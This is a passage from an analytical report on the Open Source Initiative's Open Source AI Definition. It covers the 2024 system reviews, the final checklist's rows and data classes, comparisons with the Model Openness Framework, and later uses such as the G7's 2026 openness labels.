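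StarCoder2 is a code-writing model made by the BigCode project. Zacchiroli had suggested in March that OSI include it in the document review because he believed its training dataset was unusually open. He raised it again in June, according to OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 10 June, and predicted that it would end up in the same category as BLOOM: highly transparent, with an available dataset and a restrictive licence. OSI eventually agreed with him, but it named no reviewer for the model.

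The verdict on Falcon changed without explanation. In June, Maffulli listed Falcon among the systems that failed because their makers did not share data information. By the end of the year, OSI said it would pass if TII changed the licence. A new licence would not supply the missing data information, so either someone had found that information in the meantime or one of the two verdicts is wrong.

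Pythia's problem was its dataset, the Pile, which EleutherAI had made public. The Eye, which hosted the dataset, stopped distributing it after a takedown request alleging copyright infringement. Copies still circulate by torrent, and EleutherAI will supply hashes (digital fingerprints) on request so that people can check whether a copy matches the original.

Maffulli used this history to argue against requiring datasets. Some participants wanted a versioned copy of the exact training data that anyone could fork. Under that rule, Pythia might have qualified for a few months and then lost its status even though EleutherAI had not changed the model. Maffulli thought OLMo would also fail, because its model card names datasets but not their versions. Another participant had told OSI in March that if open-source AI required openly licensed data, Pythia had never qualified, because some of the material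 in the Pile was not openly licensed.

On the published verdicts, then, the answer to OSI's original question is yes. Pythia stayed in, and Grok, Phi-2 and Llama 2 stayed out.

### Whether anyone tested the skilled-person standard

Jason Brooks, a forum participant, asked whether the reviews checked that a skilled person could recreate a substantially equivalent system from the data information. He wanted examples of people rebuilding a qualifying model, even a toy one, and compared this with his own experience patching and compiling Linux kernels without being a kernel developer.

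Maffulli answered that the validation phase was meant to confirm the hypothesis that the five data descriptions and the required code together are sufficient information. He conceded that OSI could not properly test this if its volunteers could not find the components.

Even a reviewer who located all eleven components would have established only that the documents existed and what their licences allowed. To learn whether the documents were sufficient, someone would have had to train a model from them. The reviews did not include that step, so they tested the skilled-person standard only on the assumption that a complete checklist satisfies it.

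In *An open call to test OpenVLA* (2024), a participant proposed an experiment that would have tested it directly. OpenVLA is a model for controlling robots, and both the model and its training data appeared to be openly licensed. The proposal had three steps:

1. Write a set of tests that can reliably tell whether a model is equivalent to the original OpenVLA.
2. Rebuild the model twice by identical methods, once with the original dataset and once with only the data information.
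3. Run the tests on both versions and compare them with the original.

The first step is difficult because someone has to decide how similar is similar enough. The participant suggested "functionally similar" or "practically similar" as a criterion, without defining either. Maffulli replied that OSI was talking to students at Carnegie Mellon University who planned to try something like this, but OSI's final report includes no result from them.

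In a later thread, *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, OSI acknowledged that every system that qualified during the validation phase had also released its training data. OSI's most disputed decision was to accept a description of the data in place of the data, but none of these systems had relied on a description from the start. Pythia comes closest, because its data later became hard to obtain, though people can still find copies.

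### Why OSI decided not to certify systems

The reviews also raised the question of who would judge AI systems once the definition was final. In the thread *Why and how to certify Open Source AI* (2024), Zacchiroli pointed out that OSI could act as a judge for software because there are far fewer licences than programs. Under the new definition, it might have to judge every system separately.

Josh Berkus had once certified computer systems for a set of industry benchmarks. That work took 10 to 30 hours per system, and most of the systems had between two and ten machines. He expected certifying a large language model to take weeks, and thought OSI would need full-time paid staff because a volunteer committee could not do it. Another participant thought most developers could certify themselves, leaving only disputed cases for someone else to arbitrate.

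After the reviews, Maffulli thought that the definition's wording had caused little trouble, and that the problems came from the checklist and from how hard it was for outsiders to find the components. The reviewers' accounts mostly support him, though some of their difficulties came from how OSI had written the checklist, with its combined rows and unfamiliar legal labels. He suggested that developers use the Linux Foundation's new Model Openness Tool, which could show compliance with OSI's definition as well as the MOF rating. He had already considered surveying developers, and expected EleutherAI, LLM360 and the BLOOM team to cooperate. He doubted that Meta, Mistral or xAI would, since they could benefit from the "open source" label without answering, for example by avoiding obligations under the EU's AI Act.

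The Open Source Initiative cited the difficulty of the reviews as a reason not to certify AI systems. It would keep reviewing only legal documents, just as it reviews software licences and not software projects. It added that certifying a system would require its maker's cooperation, because the maker is best placed to list the components and their legal terms. It described its verdicts as part of a learning process and "not certifications of any kind".

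The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Someone who downloads a program under an approved licence can usually see whether the source code is there, but OSI's volunteers often could not tell whether an AI developer had released the components on the checklist. Approving a licence does not help anyone find that out.

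## The final checklist and its use since 2024

The final checklist has ten required rows, one fewer than the draft that volunteers were using in May 2024, and seven optional ones.

| Group | Row | Status | Legal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets | Required, subject to the definition's text | OSI-approved terms |
| Data | Research paper | As for datasets | OSI-approved terms |
| Data | Technical report | As for datasets | OSI-approved terms |
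| Data | Data card | As for datasets | OSI-approved terms |
| Code | Data pre-processing | Required | OSI-approved licence |
| Code | Training, validation and testing | Required | OSI-approved licence |
| Code | Inference | Required | OSI-approved licence |
| Code | Supporting libraries and tools | Required | OSI-approved licence |
| Model | Model architecture | Required | OSI-approved licence |
| Model | Model parameters | Required | OSI-approved terms |
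| Data | Evaluation data | Optional | None given |
| Data | Evaluation results | Optional | None given |
| Code | Inference code for benchmark tests | Optional | None given |
| Code | Evaluation code | Optional | None given |
| Model | Model card | Optional | None given |
| Model | Sample model outputs | Optional | None given |
| Model | Model metadata | Optional | None given |

The current MOF also has 17 components, but not the same 17 as the checklist. The checklist has the 16 from the March 2024 paper plus a row for the code that runs a model on benchmark tests, which is probably left over from the pre-release list that the working groups voted on. The current MOF lacks this component but splits the model parameters into two components. The checklist keeps them in one row, so a developer who publishes only the final weights can satisfy that row.

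### How the data rows changed

In version 0.0.9 of the Open Source Initiative's *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*, four MOF components (datasets, research paper, technical report and data card) replaced the five data descriptions. The checklist ranked the four "in decreasing order of importance", but any one was enough, so the ranking had no effect on the result. Read literally, the rule let a developer meet the data requirement with a data card alone, and the checklist didn't say what the card had to contain. The definition's text asked for much more, so two reviewers could disagree about the same release if one used the checklist and the other the text.

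Version 1.0 drops the "at least one" rule and instead requires a release to satisfy the definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's notes on known issues, a release whose datasets are available should meet the data requirements. If the datasets are unavailable, a reviewer has to "extrapolate" from the paper, report and data card whether they supply what the definition requires.

This closes the data-card loophole, but the reviewer has to return to the text that the checklist was supposed to make concrete. A reviewer can answer yes or no for each of the six code and model rows, but for data has to judge whether a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, which the 2024 reviews never tested.

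The definition requires an account of how the developer obtained, selected and labelled the data, even when a release includes the datasets. The datasets themselves don't contain this account, and the pre-processing code shows how the developer filtered the data but not where the data came from. A developer who published everything without documenting it would therefore seem to pass the checklist without meeting the definition.

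### Four classes of training data

The Open Source Initiative's answers to frequently asked questions divide training data into four classes according to the legal limits on sharing them.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, preserve, modify and reshare | Share the data |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as they stay online | Say in full where to get them, and describe them in case they disappear |
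| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Say in full where to get them |
| Unshareable and non-public | Data that the developer cannot share for a reason it can explain, such as personal information | Describe them in detail |

OSI's example of unshareable data is a hospital's patient records. The description of the data should let another hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

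The rule for open data is stricter than the definition, which does not require developers to release a dataset. A laboratory that trains a model on a corpus it has the right to share, describes the corpus thoroughly and keeps it private would meet the definition as written, but not OSI's explanation of it. Maffulli also used the stricter version in *What is Open Source AI*, a set of slides from early 2025, which lists the actual dataset "when allowed" among the requirements. A reviewer who has only the checklist cannot tell which version applies.

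### Whether the datasets row should be mandatory

Critics wanted OSI to require the datasets themselves. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, Kühn (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that without the datasets, the public cannot reproduce the process that built a system. He considered publicly available, freely licensed training data the ideal form for modifying a language model, but was less sure that a definition had to require it. He expected a good answer to take at least a decade and wanted OSI to call its text "recommendations" in the meantime.

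*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a more practical objection from some Debian developers. They think their Linux distribution could not include most models that meet OSI's definition, because Debian's guidelines require source that users can redistribute, and those models' training data do not qualify.

OSI's reply is partly legal, since laws that allow training on data often forbid redistributing it. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out, for instance, that the EU copyright exception for text and data mining does not cover redistribution. Works in the public domain in one country may be protected in another, and a large dataset will almost always contain some copyrighted material by accident. OSI thinks a mandatory row would confine open-source AI to a niche of models trained only on open data and would exclude most medical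 AI. Anyone who wants a stricter standard can add requirements to OSI's.

The other part of the reply is technical and weaker. OSI says that practitioners don't necessarily use training data to modify a trained model. But people have also made thousands of versions of Llama without Meta's training or data-processing code, a point that Maffulli's slides list among the criticisms of the definition as too restrictive. If current practice decides what belongs on the list, the rows for those two kinds of code should be removed too. OSI's defence of requiring training code is that, unlike compilers, it isn't standardised, so nobody can fork a system without it. That argument is about retraining, which also requires data. OSI would answer that people can retrain with other data, as the second hospital does. The skilled-person test doesn't settle whether the result is close enough to the original.

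Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), by Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller, regards datasets as the closest thing an AI system has to source code, but accepts that there is too little openly licensed material to train large models. It describes a choice between a strong, narrow standard and a weaker, broader one, and suggests that tiers like the MOF's would avoid it. It also faults OSI for not mentioning open datasets as an optional way to meet the data requirement. The first row of the checklist does mention them, although the definition itself does not.

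Kühn warned that OSI would find it nearly impossible to tighten the rule later, because it would have to withdraw the label from systems that already qualified. So far the problem looks small, since among the systems that passed in 2024, only Pythia would obviously risk losing the label under a mandatory row.

### Licences and terms

The final checklist has two legal labels instead of three. The four code rows and the model architecture need an OSI-approved licence, as before. "OSI-approved terms" replaces both "OSD-compliant license" and "OSD-conformant terms", which had puzzled the volunteer reviewers. Version 0.0.9 had defined those two labels almost identically. One covered any licence that meets the Open Source Definition, and the other covered any licence or agreement that does.

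The new label also changes who decides whether a document conforms to the Open Source Definition. Reviewers had to work this out themselves under 0.0.9, but under 1.0 OSI "will review licenses and agreements" to make sure that they conform. This resolves the difficulty for the OLMo reviewers, who had not felt equipped to make that judgement, but only if OSI carries out the reviews. OSI's *2025 annual report* records the approval of two software licences and a discussion of ModelGo, a family of licences written for AI models. It mentions no approved terms for data or parameters. A developer who follows the MOF's preferences, with CC-BY-4.0 for documents and CDLA-Permissive-2.0 for weights, therefore has to assume that OSI would accept them.

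The checklist still requires "terms" for parameters rather than a licence, because the legal status of parameters is unsettled. The terms may not impose restrictions, and OSI requires an explicit statement, distributed with the parameters, that they are freely available to everyone. A developer who uploads weights without any statement does not meet this requirement, even if the weights later turn out to need no licence to be free.

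### The checklist and the MOF classes

No single cutoff on the MOF's range of classes separates releases that meet OSI's requirements from those that don't, as three invented releases show. OSI suggests thinking of its requirements as a "bar" laid over that range, which would mean that every release above some point passes and every release below it fails.

| Release | MOF class | Checklist result |
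|---|---|---|
| Everything that Class II requires, but no data pre-processing code | Class II | Fails |
| Every row in the required table, but no model card or evaluation results | None | Can pass |
| Everything that Class I requires, with datasets that carry no licence | Class I | Depends on the documents |

The Class II release fails because the MOF requires pre-processing code only for Class I, while OSI requires it for every release. The developer may have published a full evaluation suite and a careful model card, but these are optional on OSI's list and cannot make up for the missing code.

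The release with no model card can satisfy the OSI's definition, because its developer has published the datasets, all the code, the architecture, the parameters and the three data documents under suitable terms. But it doesn't reach even the MOF's entry level, which requires a model card and evaluation results. A release with no MOF class can therefore pass the definition while a Class II release fails, so the definition doesn't correspond to any single cutoff on the MOF's scale.

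The Class I release does not meet the checklist's datasets row because its datasets are not available under OSI-approved terms. The result then depends on whether the research paper, technical report and data card contain enough data information. A MOF class does not measure this, so even Class I, the most complete rating, may not settle whether a release meets the OSI's definition.

If a model has a Class I rating, a reviewer doesn't need to check the four code rows or the architecture, only the data and the terms for the parameters. The reviewer also has to check the pre-processing code for a Class II model, and all four code rows for a Class III model.

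### A learning tool

The document is still called *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*, but it states that it is "not an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI". OSI describes it as a learning tool and part of the process of writing the definition. This is a more limited role than that of the drafts, which the volunteers had used to evaluate systems.

OSI also lists the checklist's tie to generative AI as a known issue and says the components are not general enough for all machine learning. This is a harsher judgement than the one in the MOF paper. In 2025 OSI was still asking developers in biotechnology, medicine and computer vision to share their experiences.

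### Use in 2025 and 2026

OSI's report on the definition's first ten months doesn't name any system newly assessed with the checklist. It says that IBM's Granite and DeepSeek R1 were gradually releasing more training code and infrastructure, and praises OLMo for using only open datasets. Maffulli's earlier slides listed most of the systems that passed in 2024, but not T5, and added GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, K2 and Molmo as examples of open-source AI, without giving row-by-row evidence.

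Organisations outside OSI also made some assessments. In *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, OSI cited a comparison tool from PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, which rates generative AI systems by the definition's criteria. PEReN at first misjudged the commercial restrictions on Llama and corrected the error after OSI noticed it. The start-up Oumi published a list of models it considered compliant.

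Most of the larger studies look only at licences. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Toscano (2025), a Duke University student mentored by OSI, collected metadata for about 20,000 Hugging Face models that matched a search for the word "open". Nearly 60% had no licence, and about 23% had Apache 2.0. Toscano did not try to judge which models were open, and he could not have done so from the metadata, because a licence tag doesn't show whether the training code exists.

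The tag may not even be reliable as evidence of a licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 AI artefacts with permissive licence labels from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face. Only seven, or 1.5%, came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. Ai2, the maker of OLMo, did better than most, including both with 3.8% of its 79 artefacts. A reviewer who filled in the legal column from labels alone would not notice when these documents were missing.

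Another study, *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025), reviewed 112 language models using OSI's requirements as its baseline, but it left out much of what is specific to AI. The criteria it names, such as free redistribution and access to source code, are close to those in the old definition for software.

At least one paper has used the MOF to rate named models. *MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rated the models in its benchmark of financial tasks and put most of them in Class III. Only one, the image-and-text model llava-v1.6-vicuna-13b, reached Class II. That rating is doubtful, because the model builds on a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, whose restrictive licence the MOF does not accept. Xiao-Yang Liu co-wrote both *MultiFinBen* and the MOF paper, so this use of the framework is not quite independent.

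Governments have used the definition's wording more than the checklist. On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding "Vision" with four labels for AI. All four labels require the weights and the code needed to run the model.

| G7 label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required in full | Open source |
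| Open Source AI | Required | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

The G7's glossary repeats the definition's list of code almost item by item, including tokenizers and hyperparameter search. Its "Open Source AI" label therefore covers all six of the checklist's code and model rows. The label is stricter about data. Developers must release their datasets by default and may substitute data information only for data they cannot share. The Open Source Initiative (2026), whose staff helped draft the text over three months, acknowledged this difference. It also noted that the G7 asks for data information only where the data are missing, whereas OSI's definition always requires it.

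The G7 calls openness a spectrum, while OSI had insisted in 2025 that open source is a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. The positions are compatible as long as "Open Source AI" keeps a fixed lower limit, as it does in the G7's scheme.

The United Nations University study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) prefers the MOF, recommending it as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. No AI system had yet received that status. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which grants it, also worked on the study and had endorsed OSI's definition in 2024.

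OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) likewise favours measuring openness by component, with the MOF as one example, and says that OSI's definition "did not gain support". This is overstated, since much of the definition reappears in the G7 text. OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, was an early critic of the definition, and told the news site FOSS Force about a year after its release that it had opened "an unnecessary can of worms".

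### Plans for a revision

OSI has not revised the checklist or the definition, and it had announced no new version of either on its forum by mid-September 2026. In its final report on the drafting process, OSI promised that a committee would suggest changes to the definition every quarter. Maffulli proposed in his slides to fix minor problems in 2025 and major ones by the last quarter of 2026.

In 2025, OSI's work on AI focused mainly on data governance, with a white paper and an online conference. Limited funding may explain some of the delay. OSI's grant income fell from $249,000 to $50,000 that year, and it spent about $58,000 on AI, 9% of its programme budget. In its annual report, OSI says it will "advance" the definition in 2026 but doesn't mention the checklist.

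Maffulli's successor, Duane O'Brien, has since handed most of the AI work to a new fellowship and hired Toscano for it. He announced an August conference session on the future of the definition in a July newsletter, *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report* (O'Brien, 2026).
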